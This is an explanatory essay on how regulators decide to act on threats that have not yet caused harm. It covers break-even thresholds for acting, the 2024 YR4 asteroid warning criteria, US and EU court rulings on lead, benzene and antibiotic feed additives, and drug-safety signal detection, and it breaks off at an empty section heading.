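# How regulators and security agencies decide to act on threats that have not yet caused harm

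## Evidence and thresholds when nothing has happened yet

Regulators and security agencies usually judge a threat by the harm it has already done. Road-safety officials count crashes, and aviation authorities count failures per flight. But some threats have to be judged before they have caused any harm. Researchers may take over a car's brakes in a laboratory before any criminal has tried it. A cipher may start to look weak although, as far as anyone knows, no one has broken it. An AI developer may find that a new model can do something that could cause severe harm. Officials then have to decide whether to act, how strongly, and on what evidence. Waiting for proof means that some people are harmed first, while acting on every plausible warning means spending money and losing credibility over threats that would have come to nothing.

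Incident history is the record of harm a threat has already caused, which can be used to estimate how often such harm occurs. A threat has no incident history if that record is empty or too thin to yield a frequency. Rare threats, such as asteroid strikes, can still have an incident history. *Lessons Learned from Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4* (Borzych, 2025), a review for NASA, describes an object about 20 metres across that exploded over Chelyabinsk, Russia, in 2013, damaging more than 7,200 buildings and injuring more than 1,500 people.

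A lack of recorded harm does not by itself show that the risk is low. If *n* comparable exposures have passed without harm, we can be 95% confident only that the rate of harm is below about 3/*n*. At that confidence level, a thousand years without harm would rule out a yearly rate above about 0.3%, but a new technology's first month on sale is too short to rule out even a high yearly rate.

### Evidence that can stand in for incidents

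Officials use a record of past incidents to estimate the probability of harm. That probability depends on whether the harm is possible and whether someone or something will cause it. The evidence available in place of incidents does not help equally with both questions.

Theory and modelling predict harm from known causes. Astronomers can calculate the probability of an asteroid impact eight years ahead because they know the laws of motion and can measure the asteroid's orbit. Few other fields have laws and measurements this reliable. A model based on a guess about how a chemical acts at low doses, or about what an attacker will try, is only as accurate as that guess, and no model can reveal a mechanism that its builders left out.

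A demonstration shows under controlled conditions that a harm is possible, without causing it in the world. It supports a narrower conclusion than a model does, but more firmly, because researchers have actually done the thing in question. It doesn't show how often the harm would occur. The researchers may have had months of access and unusual skill, and real attackers may have an easier way to achieve the same end, or no interest in it. A failed demonstration is weak evidence of safety, since the next team may succeed.

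The first suspected cases, such as a few patients who fall ill after taking a new drug, suggest that harm is already occurring, which a laboratory demonstration cannot do. But they do not establish the cause, because some of those patients would have fallen ill anyway. An official with five reports also cannot calculate a rate of illness without knowing how many people took the drug.

Demonstrations leave open whether anyone intends to cause harm, and intelligence about an adversary's access or intent helps answer that question. Blum and Paté-Cornell (2018), in *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises*, model how an analyst should use such intelligence. They separate the adversary's intentions and capabilities, which change slowly, from the current state of its plans, which the analyst has to infer from signals of varying reliability. In one of their examples, a state has a reactor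 and a small enrichment plant. It may go no further if it wants energy independence and lacks the industry to do more, but the same facilities may be a step towards a weapon if the state fears for its territory and has the necessary industry.

Their main case is Pearl Harbor. They find that the Japanese fleet's radio silence in December 1941 carried considerable information, which analysts misread at the time. Intelligence is also weak because adversaries conceal, deceive and change their minds, and because outsiders can seldom check a claim whose source is secret.

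### When acting pays

An institution's evidentiary threshold is the kind and strength of evidence it requires before taking a given action. Weather forecasters have a simple way to set a probability threshold. Palmer and Richardson (2014), in *Decisions, decisions…!*, consider someone who will lose L if bad weather comes and can pay C for protection. If the probability of bad weather is p, the risk is pL, so protection is worth buying when pL exceeds C. If protection costs a tenth of the loss, the threshold is 10%.

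That version assumes that protection works completely. Suppose instead that a measure removes only a fraction e of the risk. Doing nothing has an expected cost of pL. Acting has an expected cost of C + (1 − e)pL: the price of the measure plus the risk that remains. Acting is cheaper when C is less than epL, which rearranges to

**p > C/(eL)**

Zhu, Toth and colleagues (2001) reach the same result in *On the Economic Value of Ensemble Based Weather Forecasts* by separating the loss that protection can prevent from the loss it cannot, and comparing the cost of protection with only the preventable loss.

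If a measure costs $2 million and halves the risk of a $1 billion harm, the threshold for acting is $2 million divided by $500 million, or 0.4%, which is one chance in 250. An institution that acted on 250 threats at this threshold would spend $500 million. On average, one threat would be real and the measure would save $500 million on it, so the institution would break even.

It would also have raised 249 false alarms, each time acting against a threat that would not have caused the harm. In this example, a false alarm wastes $2 million, while a missed threat, meaning a real one on which nobody acted in time, forgoes a net saving of $498 million. Because missing a threat costs so much more, a sensible institution will be wrong most of the times it acts, and a string of false alarms does not prove that it set its threshold badly.

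The public may stop trusting warnings even when officials were right to issue them. Roulston and Smith (2004), in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, point out that a forecaster who rationally warns at a 10% probability may be wrong in up to 90% of warnings, and that people who stop listening get no benefit from the next one. In one version of their model, the share of people who heed a warning equals the probability at which forecasters issue it. The best warning threshold for an inexpensive precaution then rises to about 58%, close to the 60% that Britain's Met Office was using for early warnings of severe weather. But in their examples, this adjustment cuts expected costs by under 5% when confident forecasts are rare and the audience is very intolerant of error. Threats without incident history look more like that case because they seldom produce a confident forecast, so lost trust is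 only a modest reason for officials to hold back.

By the same formula, a threat can justify a cheap measure but not a costly one. A second measure against the same $1 billion harm might cost $200 million and remove 80% of the risk, which gives it a threshold of 25%. If the probability of harm is 1%, the cheap measure prevents an expected $5 million of harm for $2 million, while the expensive one prevents $8 million for $200 million. Once the cheap measure is in place, the expensive one removes only a further 30% of the original risk, so its threshold rises to about 67%.

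It follows that responses should be graded, with more burdensome measures requiring stronger evidence. *A scoring framework for tiered warnings and multicategorical forecasts* (2021) applies this idea to weather warnings by tying a specific protective action to each level. Whether a threat is "proven enough to act on" therefore depends on the action being considered.

### Waiting, and probabilities in dispute

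Besides acting now or never, the two options considered so far, officials can usually wait and learn more. In Blum and Paté-Cornell's model, an analyst makes the decision again in each period, weighing how much new intelligence could change the probabilities against the lead time a response needs.

With the same figures and a probability of 1%, taking the $2 million measure at once has an expected cost of $7 million: $2 million for the measure and $5 million of remaining risk. Suppose instead that the institution waits for an investigation that will soon establish for certain whether the threat is real. If the measure will work just as well afterwards, waiting has an expected cost of about $5 million, since the institution buys the measure only if it needs it. But if the delay means that the measure removes only 20% of the risk instead of 50%, the expected cost of waiting rises to about $8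 million, and acting at once is better. Much of the argument for early action rests on this loss of effectiveness, which is largest when the harm is irreversible.

The threshold should be lower for reversible measures. If officials could stop the $2 million measure after a false alarm and recover three-quarters of the money, the threshold would drop from 0.4% to about 0.1%. This reduction doesn't apply to a measure that nobody can undo, which also prevents officials from changing course when they have better information.

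All of this assumes that someone can estimate the probability p. Weather services can check their estimates against past results. In an example from Zhu and colleagues, half of a set of forecast runs predict an event that occurs only 40% of the time, and forecasters notice the bias in past results and correct for it. A threat with no incident history can't be checked this way. If one expert puts the probability at 0.01% and another at 5%, a threshold of 0.4% falls between them, so the two estimates lead to opposite decisions. *Non-probabilistic odds and forecasting with imperfect models* (2015) deals with models whose odds for and against an event do not amount to a probability, and in some of its cases the right decision depends on both figures.

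The rule is still useful when the experts disagree, because not every disagreement affects the decision. An advisory letter that cost $5,000 and removed a tenth of the risk would have a threshold of 0.005%, below both experts' estimates, so officials could send it before the experts agreed. The rule's other terms are also open to dispute. Zhu and colleagues concede that money cannot express every loss, such as loss of life. And when the possible loss is vast, the threshold becomes tiny. For a $1 trillion harm, the $2 million measure would be worth its cost at a probability of one in 250,000, which nobody can distinguish from a probability ten times smaller without a very good model. Courts reviewing regulators have had to devise tests for such cases, and the same problem arises in the debate over how much evidence AI policy needs.

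### A threshold fixed in advance: asteroid 2024 YR4

Institutions can avoid some of the argument over a particular threat by agreeing on thresholds before it appears. Two bodies set up on a United Nations recommendation did this for asteroids: the International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN), which links observatories and space institutions, and the Space Mission Planning Advisory Group (SMPAG), in which space agencies plan a response. Their *Status report by the International Asteroid Warning Network* (2017) contains the criteria.

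| Action | Chance of impact | Size of object | Time to impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issue an international warning | above 1% | above 10 m | no limit |
| Begin preparedness planning on the ground | above 10% | above 20 m | within 20 years |
| Begin planning possible space missions | above 1% | above 50 m | within 50 years |

The two groups describe the 1% figure as a compromise between alarmism and warning too late. They chose 20 metres as the lower limit for ground planning because the damage at Chelyabinsk, from an object they estimate at about 18 metres, had surprised them. Planning a space mission requires less certainty than planning an evacuation because a mission needs years of lead time and planning one costs far less than launching it, whereas ground planners need to know roughly where the object would fall.

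A telescope in Chile discovered the asteroid 2024 YR4 on 27 December 2024. The first calculations put its chance of hitting Earth on 22 December 2032 at about 0.05%. By 27 January 2025, three centres, at NASA, at the European Space Agency (ESA) and in Italy, agreed that the chance had passed 1%. Two days later the International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN) sent its first formal warning outside an exercise, *Potential for Impact of Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4 on 22 December 2032* (2025). It put the chance at 1.3% and the asteroid's size at 40 to 90 metres, with blast damage possible up to 50 kilometres from the impact site. According to the warning, the estimated chance might climb to "a couple tens of percent" but would more likely fall back below 1%. The UN's space office passed the warning to member states on 30 January.

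The space agencies did not start formal mission planning, although the asteroid's chance of impact had passed 1% and it was probably larger than 50 metres. SMPAG concluded on 31 January that it was "too early to take immediate action", and on 5 February, with the chance at 1.6%, that recommending missions would be premature. Borzych explains that the criteria are guidance, not orders. The asteroid would stay visible until April or May, and the agencies reasoned that they could wait for more observations "with little lost time". Waiting longer would have lost more time, because they could not observe it again until 2028, four years before the possible impact. According to IAWN's *20th Meeting of the Steering Committee* (2025), the warning network would notify governments again if the chance passed 10%, dropped below 1%, or was still above 1% when the asteroid faded from view.

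NASA's estimate of the probability of impact kept rising until 18 February, when it reached 3.1%, the highest it had recorded for an object of that size or larger, according to NASA's *Latest Calculations Conclude Asteroid 2024 YR4 Now Poses No Significant Threat* (2025). ESA's figure that day was 2.8% and the Italian centre's was 2.3%. NASA's figure fell to 1.5% after one more night of observations and to 0.28% after the next. On 24 February, IAWN's *Final Notification* (2025) gave the all-clear, with a probability of 0.004%, or one in 26,000.

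The estimate rose even though nothing about the asteroid had changed. ESA (2025) explained at the time that as astronomers narrow down where an object will be, Earth at first fills a larger share of the shrinking region of possible positions, so the probability rises. If Earth then falls outside that region, the probability collapses. NASA's orbit specialists had expected the rise, and their simulations in mid-January gave a 70% chance that the estimate would go above 1%. A sound estimate of 3% will go to zero about 97 times in 100, so it was a mistake to read the rise from 1% to 3% as a trend.

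The chance of impact never came near 10%, so the criteria never required preparedness planning on the ground. NASA also held back its studies of how to deflect the asteroid and declined to name places at risk beyond the broad band across three continents given in the warning. The agencies' response was mostly telescope observations, including some with the James Webb Space Telescope, while some specialists sketched missions informally. ESA asked whether NASA's Lucy spacecraft could observe the asteroid on its way to Jupiter's orbit. Analysts found that this would be risky and costly, and that a month of observations from the ground could improve the orbit estimate just as much.

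In the terms used above, the warning of 29 January was a false alarm, and it did little harm. Conditions were also about as favourable as they get in such cases: the probability could be calculated from physics, three centres checked it independently, no adversary was trying to mislead them, and everyone knew when better evidence would arrive. Limiting the harm from false alarms will matter more in future. Borzych reports that two new observatories should find about ten times as many near-Earth objects as astronomers find now, and that one of the hard parts of the work is alerting observers early without raising too many false alarms.

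## What courts have required of regulators who act before harm is proved

Astronomers could calculate the chance that 2024 YR4 would hit Earth, but officials who regulate chemicals rarely have such a figure. A company facing an expensive order can argue in court that the regulator has no proof of harm, and judges then have to decide how much evidence the law requires. Judges also have to deal with vast but very improbable harms, for which the break-even rule is of little use.

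### Lead in petrol

The leading American ruling on action before proof is *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency*, decided in 1976 by the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. Refiners had added lead to petrol since 1923 to make engines run more efficiently, and by the early 1970s cars produced about 90% of the lead in American air. Nobody disputed that lead is toxic in high concentrations, but researchers could not isolate the effect of car exhaust because people also took in lead from food and some children ate flakes of lead paint.

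In 1970 Congress allowed the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to control any fuel additive whose emissions "will endanger the public health or welfare". In November 1973 the EPA found that lead from cars presented "a significant risk of harm", particularly to city children. It ordered refiners to reduce lead in stages, over five years, to an average of 0.5 grams per gallon. Makers of the additives sued. A panel of three judges set the rule aside, but the full court reheard the case and upheld the rule by five votes to four.

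The manufacturers argued that "will endanger" required proof of actual harm. Judge J. Skelly Wright, writing for the majority, replied that a hurricane can endanger a town that escapes unharmed, so a law against danger must allow action before anyone is hurt. He found support elsewhere in the same Act, where Congress had in effect required more proof for broader measures. The EPA had to find that a pollutant had an actual adverse effect before it could begin setting national air-quality standards, which oblige every state to act, but it had to find only danger before taking the narrower step of controlling a fuel additive.

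Ethyl Corporation argued, as a fallback, that the harm must at least be probable. Wright refused to set a minimum probability, because danger also depends on how severe the harm would be. He relied on *Reserve Mining v. EPA* (1975), in which another appeals court ordered a company to stop dumping asbestos-like waste into Lake Superior, a source of drinking water. The evidence that swallowing the waste caused cancer was inconclusive, but the judges considered cancer a grave enough harm to justify the order. Because the risk was remote, they gave the company a reasonable time to comply.

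Wright concluded that the risk needed to justify regulation is "inversely proportional to the harm to be avoided". The break-even formula has the same property but also includes the cost of the measure, which Wright's test does not explicitly mention. He did consider that the EPA had ordered a gradual reduction rather than a ban.

He also explained why the EPA had no better proof. Emissions had been at their current level for 20 years at most, while the harm might take a lifetime to appear. Everyone breathed some lead, so there was no unexposed group for comparison, and researchers could not ethically give people toxic doses to speed up the result. The EPA had instead combined several kinds of evidence with different weaknesses. It calculated how much airborne lead, added to an average diet, would raise a person's blood lead to 40 micrograms per 100 grams, the level it treated as a warning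 sign. Parts of large cities already had that much lead in the air. Surveys found that blood lead rose with air lead within cities, but they couldn't control for diet. Two laboratory experiments that accounted for diet found that people absorbed about as much lead from the air as the EPA had calculated.

No single study was conclusive, but Wright held that the EPA did not need one that was. He said judges should ask whether the evidence as a whole gave the decision a rational basis. The EPA could rely on trends, suspected relationships and theoretical projections, though not on "hunches or wild guesses". He conceded that the court might also have upheld a decision not to regulate lead, so the test allowed a regulator to act on such evidence without requiring it to.

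Judge Malcolm Wilkey, dissenting with two colleagues, thought the dispute over the legal standard had become largely semantic. He objected to the evidence and to the way the EPA had assembled it. Every other government department that commented on the EPA's earlier drafts had criticised its case. The EPA then turned to new studies, some received only weeks before it issued the rule, and critics had little or no chance to examine them. One team in Newark had found no significant link between children's blood lead and traffic in May 1973, but had found one by November, after adding more children with low blood lead to the study. Judge George MacKinnon, in a separate dissent, accepted that the law was precautionary but would have sent the rule back for public comment and a firmer factual basis.

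Wilkey's complaint about procedure was serious, because outside criticism is one of the few checks on an agency's estimate when there is no incident history to test it against. Later evidence favoured the EPA on the substance. A national health survey showed that average blood lead in the United States fell by more than a third between 1976 and 1980, as the use of leaded petrol declined.

### Benzene in the workplace

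The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace regulator, lost a similar case because it had not shown that the risk was large enough to matter. In 1978 it cut the legal limit for benzene, an industrial chemical that can cause leukaemia at high exposures, from 10 parts per million (ppm) in workplace air to 1 ppm. OSHA's policy was to presume that no amount of a carcinogen is safe unless proven otherwise, and to set the lowest limit that industry could feasibly meet. OSHA estimated that the rule would require $266 million of investment and at least $187 million in first-year running costs, and would reduce exposure for about 35,000 workers.

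The Supreme Court rejected the rule five to four, without a majority opinion. Justice Stevens (1980) wrote for the plurality, the largest group of justices on the winning side, in *Industrial Union Department, AFL-CIO v. American Petroleum Institute*. The statute allowed OSHA to set standards "reasonably necessary or appropriate" to provide safe employment. Stevens reasoned that "safe" does not mean free of risk, since people drive cars and breathe city air without calling either unsafe. OSHA therefore had to find that workers faced a significant risk under the existing limit and that a new limit would reduce it. Without this requirement, OSHA's policy would let it impose enormous costs to regulate thousands of suspected carcinogens, perhaps for little benefit.

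OSHA had made no such finding. Most of its evidence concerned exposures well above 10 ppm. Only one study, by Dow Chemical, linked lower levels to leukaemia. It found three leukaemia deaths among 594 workers, against an expected 0.2. But all three had probably worked with other possible carcinogens, and Dow found no leukaemia deaths among workers with much higher exposure to benzene. OSHA said only that the study was consistent with a risk. It had never asked for comments on whether 10 ppm was dangerous, and it declined to estimate how many deaths the new limit would prevent.

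According to Stevens, OSHA had to show that a significant risk was more likely than not. He wrote that a one-in-a-billion chance of fatal cancer from a drink of chlorinated water clearly would not be significant, but that a reasonable person might well act on a one-in-a-thousand chance of death from regularly breathing petrol vapour containing 2% benzene. He denied that this requirement was a "mathematical straitjacket", and said that OSHA could make cautious assumptions as long as reputable scientists supported them. Only two other justices joined this part of his opinion, although a fourth agreed that OSHA had to find a significant risk.

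The risks in the two examples differ by a factor of a million, and OSHA's opponents had supplied an estimate close to the higher one. An industry witness testified that current exposures would cause at most two deaths every six years among about 30,000 workers. Over 45 years, that rate would mean 15 deaths among the same workers, or one in 2,000, which is half the risk in Stevens's example of a significant one. OSHA rejected the estimate and said that it had to choose the most protective limit in any case. It might have done better to accept the estimate and argue that the risk was significant.

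Justice Thurgood Marshall, writing for the four dissenters, thought the plurality had asked for proof that science often could not provide. Nobody could yet measure the risk at low doses, he wrote, so requiring proof of its size left workers to bear the uncertainty. Stevens answered for the plurality that OSHA could set a limit and still require monitoring and medical tests for workers exposed below it. These measures would cost less than a stricter limit and would help show whether one was needed. OSHA could also use them to remove unusually vulnerable workers before they suffered permanent damage.

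Having to find a significant risk did not mean that OSHA also had to weigh costs against benefits. The Supreme Court left that question open in 1980, but in its Cotton Dust ruling a year later it upheld a limit that OSHA had set without such a comparison. According to the Environmental Law Reporter (1981), the decision also cast serious doubt on cost-benefit analysis as a basis for rules under other environmental laws. OSHA adopted the 1 ppm limit for benzene again in 1987, this time with numerical estimates of the risk, after some workers had spent nine more years under the old limit.

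### Antibiotics in animal feed

European judges applied the precautionary principle, which holds that scientific uncertainty does not justify delaying measures against a serious threat. Farmers had long fed animals small doses of antibiotics to make them grow faster. Scientists feared that bacteria in the animals would become resistant and pass that resistance to bacteria that infect people, making related medicines ineffective. In December 1998 the Council of the European Union, which represents the member governments, banned four of these antibiotics. According to a court press release reprinted by Times Higher Education, no one had proved a link between their use and resistance in humans, but the World Health Organization and other bodies had recommended ending the practice.

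Pfizer was the only producer of virginiamycin, one of the four antibiotics. It challenged the ban in the EU's Court of First Instance and asked the court to suspend it until judgment. The court's president refused because economic interests could not outweigh the protection of public health (EU Court of First Instance, *Orders of the President of the Court of First Instance*, 1999). American judges had done the opposite in May 1977, when they blocked an emergency benzene limit of 1 ppm two days before it was due to take effect. Pfizer therefore bore the financial cost of waiting for a judgment, while in the benzene case any harm from waiting fell on exposed workers.

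The court that ruled against Pfizer in 2002 applied a two-part test, which the law-journal commentary *Precautionary Principle* quotes. Regulators do not need "conclusive scientific evidence of the reality of the risk", because the precautionary principle applies only where the science is uncertain, and if they had to wait for people to fall ill, prevention would come too late. But they may not act on a "purely hypothetical" risk that rests on unverified conjecture. The judges reasoned that nobody can prove the complete absence of risk. If a mere possibility were enough, regulators could ban any product.

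The court required scientific data to support the existence of a risk, but not to demonstrate it fully. Before acting, the authorities had to obtain as thorough a scientific assessment as the urgency allowed, from independent and well-qualified experts who worked transparently. The experts would explain the risk, and the political institutions would then decide whether it was acceptable. The EU's scientific committee had concluded that virginiamycin posed no immediate danger. The court let the Council depart from that advice because the Council had given scientific reasons of comparable weight, drawing on other expert reports and on research in Denmark. In a twin case about another of the four antibiotics, *Alpharma Inc. v Council of the European Union* (2002), the EU Court of First Instance described acting without the committee's opinion as exceptional, but upheld that ban too.

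The judges therefore applied the test less strictly than they had stated it. *Antibiotics, the Precautionary Principle and the Court in First Instance*, an academic commentary on the two cases, criticizes them for being lenient in applying their own requirements, including the requirement for a thorough risk assessment. The EU went on to ban the remaining antibiotic growth promoters from 2006.

### Burden of proof, numbers and deference

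The regulator had to justify acting in all three cases, but the burden varied greatly. OSHA needed "substantial evidence" because its statute required it. The EPA needed only a rational basis, and Wright said the judges did not have to decide whether its evidence was substantial. In Europe, Pfizer had to show that the Council had made a manifest error. Legislators can also reverse the burden. Stevens noted that Congress had done so for some toxic substances by requiring opponents of a rule to prove that the substance was safe.

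None of the courts required an exact probability. Stevens came closest, by asking OSHA to quantify the risk well enough to call it significant "in an understandable way". Chief Justice Warren Burger, who joined the opinion, admitted that it was hard to say precisely what this meant. The EPA had calculated exposures in detail but had not estimated how many people would be harmed, and the Council could rely on a qualitative scientific case. The benzene ruling did not overturn the reasoning in the lead case, because the EPA had made the finding that OSHA left out.

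The judges who upheld the lead rule disagreed about how closely a court should examine scientific evidence. Chief Judge David Bazelon thought it dangerous for "technically illiterate judges" to weigh it, and wanted them to focus on whether the agency had followed a fair and open procedure. Judge Harold Leventhal replied that judges had to learn enough of the science to recognise an irrational decision. Leventhal's approach is better suited to threats that have not yet caused harm, because an agency can follow every procedure and still reach a conclusion its evidence does not support.

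### Can precaution justify anything?

Cass Sunstein, an American legal scholar, argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that the precautionary principle in its strong form gives no guidance. Most decisions carry risks on both sides, so a regulator who must avoid every uncertain harm can neither act nor refrain from acting. In his view, the principle seems useful only because people notice some risks and overlook others. The refiners argued similarly that without lead they would need more crude oil, which was scarce, to make petrol of the same quality. The American law firm Keller & Heckman makes a different objection in *And You Thought Tariff Based Trade Barriers Were a Curse*, that the Pfizer ruling allows politics to override science.

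The courts' evidence requirements answer the charge that precaution can justify anything, because they bar regulators from acting on conjecture, however terrible the imagined harm. The break-even formula does not. OSHA lost its benzene case under these requirements, and two months after the Pfizer judgment the same European court annulled the withdrawal of several medicines. Its *Judgment of the Court of First Instance in Joined Cases T-74/00* required regulators to reassess a medicine's benefits and risks when new data raised doubts, but found that the legal condition for withdrawal had not been met.

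These requirements do less to answer Sunstein's objection, because good evidence that a product is dangerous does not show that its replacement is safer, so legislators have to address substitutes separately. American law required the EPA to find that the likely substitute for a fuel additive would endanger health less before it prohibited the additive. Wright noted that this duty did not strictly apply to the lead rule, which reduced the additive without prohibiting it. In the EU, regulators must show that a measure is proportionate, which includes weighing its costs and benefits. Sunstein accepts a narrower precautionary principle for catastrophic risks whose probability nobody can estimate, provided that regulators also consider the cost of precautions and the dangers those precautions create.

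### After the end of Chevron deference

In *Chevron v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1984), the Supreme Court told judges to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. It overruled that decision in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), and American judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means. Wright had given "great deference" to the EPA's reading of "will endanger", which a judge could not do today. But he also defended that reading with the ordinary meaning of "endanger" and the structure of the Act. Congress removed most of the doubt in 1977 by extending the provision to emissions that "may reasonably be anticipated to endanger" health. The significant-risk test is even less vulnerable to *Loper Bright*, because Stevens had rejected OSHA's reading of its statute and substituted his own.

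After *Loper Bright*, courts still defer to agencies on facts and policy. In *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025), a dispute over the environmental review of a railway in Utah, the Supreme Court reaffirmed that judges should defer most when an agency makes predictions or scientific judgements. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research*, also decided in 2025, the majority declined to tighten the existing limits on how much discretion Congress may give to agencies. Justice William Rehnquist had argued in the benzene case that Congress acted unconstitutionally by leaving OSHA to choose between workers' lives and industry's costs.

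An American agency facing a new kind of threat is therefore more likely to lose in court because of the wording of its statute than because its science is incomplete. If Congress wrote the law with other dangers in mind, judges may decide that it does not cover the new one, however good the evidence. When the law clearly allows action against a risk, the agency can rely on inconclusive studies, as the EPA did with lead, if it explains how they support its decision.

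## Drug safety: from a handful of reports to a warning or withdrawal

Drug regulators work under laws written for drug risks, so they argue more about how many cases justify action than about whether they have the authority to act. They usually start investigating after a few patients have fallen ill. Drug safety is therefore a poor guide to acting when there have been no incidents, but it shows how few suspected injuries can justify a decision.

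Trials done before a drug goes on sale are too small to reveal rare reactions. If 3,000 people take a drug in a trial and none has a particular reaction, the trial rules out only rates above about one in 1,000. A reaction that affects one patient in 100,000 will probably first appear after the drug is on sale.

### Finding a pattern in voluntary reports

Once a drug is on sale, doctors, patients and manufacturers send regulators reports of suspected side effects. This is called spontaneous reporting, and some policy proposals would copy it for AI systems. EudraVigilance, the European Union database run by the European Medicines Agency (EMA), received nearly 1.8 million reports about marketed medicines in 2025, according to EMA's *2025 Annual Report on EudraVigilance* (2026).

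Each report records only a suspicion, and nobody knows how many reactions go unreported, so regulators cannot calculate a rate of illness from the reports alone. Instead, they look for disproportionality, where a reaction makes up an unusually large share of the reports about one drug. To measure it, they sort every report in the database into four groups.

| | Reports of this reaction | Reports of other reactions |
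|---|---|---|
| This drug | a | b |
| All other drugs | c | d |

The reporting odds ratio compares the two rows:

**ROR = (a/b) / (c/d)**

A ratio of 1 means that the reaction is no more prominent in reports about this drug than in reports about other drugs. Because a small number of reports can produce a high ratio by chance, analysts also calculate a 95% confidence interval. Its two ends are

**exp[ln(ROR) ± 1.96 × √(1/a + 1/b + 1/c + 1/d)]**

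According to the review *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems*, the usual screen flags a drug and reaction if there are at least three reports (five in some systems) and the lower end of the confidence interval is above 1.

Suppose a database holds 1,000 reports about a new drug, of which five describe liver failure, and two million reports about other drugs, of which 2,000 do. Then a = 5, b = 995, c = 2,000 and d = 1,998,000, which gives a ratio of about 5.0 and a lower bound of about 2.1. The screen flags the drug, and analysts look at it more closely. If only two of the 1,000 reports described liver failure, the ratio would still be about 2.0, but the lower bound would fall to about 0.5 and the drug would not be flagged. Three reports would give a lower bound just under 1 and four would give about 1.5, so even in a database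 this large, one or two more reports can determine whether analysts investigate.

A regulator can make the screen stricter by requiring a higher ratio or more reports. Tests on EudraVigilance tried both changes with a set of known adverse reactions. They used a measure similar to the odds ratio, except that it divides a by all the reports about the drug, a + b, instead of by b. When the threshold for the lower bound was raised, the screen produced fewer false alarms but missed many real reactions. Raising the minimum number of reports from three to five cut false alarms by 25%, but the screen also missed 12% of the real reactions it would otherwise have detected early. Some of those might still have come to light later or by other means.

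That trade is better for an old drug, where a stricter screen would do less harm because doctors already know most of the side effects. EMA's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Module IX Addendum I* (2017) likewise recommends requiring a minimum number of reports to limit false alarms, and suggests that thresholds could vary with a drug's time on the market. It warns that a screen set too low also causes missed threats, because analysts chasing false alarms have less time for the real ones.

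Passing the screen does not show that a drug is dangerous, or that it is more dangerous than its competitors. News coverage can prompt doctors to report a reaction they would otherwise have ignored. The disease the drug treats may also make patients prone to the reaction. The 2×2 table contains no information about either, so someone has to read the reports.

### How a signal becomes a warning

A safety signal is information that suggests a medicine may cause a new harm and is strong enough to justify investigation. In the EU, a statistical flag must pass several checks before it leads to action, and EMA's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Module IX* (2017) divides this process into stages.

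Detection is the search for possible signals through statistical analysis, individual reports or published research. In the next stage, validation, assessors decide whether the evidence justifies further analysis. They remove duplicate reports and check whether the drug's leaflet already lists the reaction. They look for cases in which the illness began at a plausible time after the dose, stopped when the patient stopped taking the drug, or returned when the patient took it again. A few well-documented cases like these can be more persuasive than many vague ones.

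Confirmation follows within 30 days. A designated member state, or the member of EMA's safety committee responsible for the drug, decides that the full committee should examine the signal. Confirming a signal does not establish that the drug is the cause. The committee then assesses all the available evidence and may ask for more. It can decide to continue routine monitoring, change the product information, write to doctors directly or begin a formal review of whether the drug should stay on the market.

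*EMA: Signal Management Improved After Pharmacovigilance Reforms* (Mezher, 2019) covers the first six years after the EU reformed this system in 2012. Regulators reviewed more than 26,000 potential signals, validated 563 and confirmed 465. By the end of the period, the committee had discussed 453 of them, and 50.3% of its recommendations led to changes in product information. *Medicine product information changed 228 times* (The Pharmaceutical Journal, 2019) reports 228 such changes.

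So fewer than one potential signal in 100 led to a new or revised warning. Regulators dropped many of the others because the leaflet already mentioned the reaction, which does not make them false alarms in the sense used earlier. The EU can use a sensitive screen because a discarded signal takes up only some of an assessor's time, and a signal has no effect on patients or companies until it has passed several more checks.

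The more recent figures are similar. In 2025 EMA reviewed 1,201 potential signals and its committee assessed 60 confirmed ones, although the 60 also include signals for drugs that only national authorities monitor. Twenty-six of the 60 led to changes in product information, 12 needed only routine monitoring, one led to a formal review, and 21 were still open at the end of the year. Manufacturers contributed little to finding signals. Under a pilot scheme that ran from 2018 until the EU ended it in 2025, they sent regulators 61 separate notifications of signals, and regulators confirmed one.

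The committee took a median of five months from confirming a signal to recommending a measure, but its fastest recommendation took five days, according to EMA's *Six-year review shows success of the EU signal management system*. *A description of signals during the first 18 months* (2014) covers the committee's first 125 signals and finds that when the committee decided to write to doctors, it usually made that decision at the first meeting. The drugs behind these signals had been on the market for a median of 12 years, so a long period without a known problem did not guarantee that a drug was safe.

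### What American law requires for each step

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) needs stronger grounds to impose more burdensome measures, and Congress and the agency have written many of the thresholds for doing so into law.

| Measure | Grounds |
|---|---|
| Require the manufacturer to run a study | A signal of serious risk, or data indicating the potential for one |
| Add a warning to the label | "Reasonable evidence of a causal association" with a clinically significant hazard |
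| Advise against any use in certain patients | A known hazard, as opposed to a theoretical one |
| Withdraw approval | Evidence that the drug is unsafe, or is no longer shown to be safe |
| Suspend approval before a hearing | An imminent hazard to public health |

By law, the FDA may require a study only if it finds that reports and routine surveillance will not answer the question. It may require a clinical trial only if a less demanding study would not be enough. The regulation on warnings does not require definite proof that the drug causes the harm.

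In 2007 Congress gave the FDA the power to order studies and label changes for drugs it had already approved. Before then, even when the agency thought the evidence justified a new warning, it had to negotiate the wording with the manufacturer. It spent more than a year negotiating with Merck over how the label for the painkiller Vioxx should describe the drug's heart risks.

The FDA can withdraw a drug's approval without proving that the drug does more harm than good. Courts have held that once the agency produces new evidence raising serious doubts about safety, the manufacturer has to show that the drug is safe. In the benzene case, by contrast, the regulator had to prove that the risk was significant. But a drug's manufacturer is entitled to a hearing before approval is withdrawn, which can take years. The health secretary can suspend approval immediately in an emergency, but has done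 so for only one drug, the diabetes treatment phenformin, in 1977. In most other cases manufacturers have withdrawn dangerous drugs themselves, often under pressure from the FDA.

The FDA licenses vaccines under a separate statute and can suspend a licence if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the product is a danger to health. It needs no legal finding to recommend that doctors stop using a product, as it did with a Covid-19 vaccine in 2021.

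### Six blood clots and a vaccine

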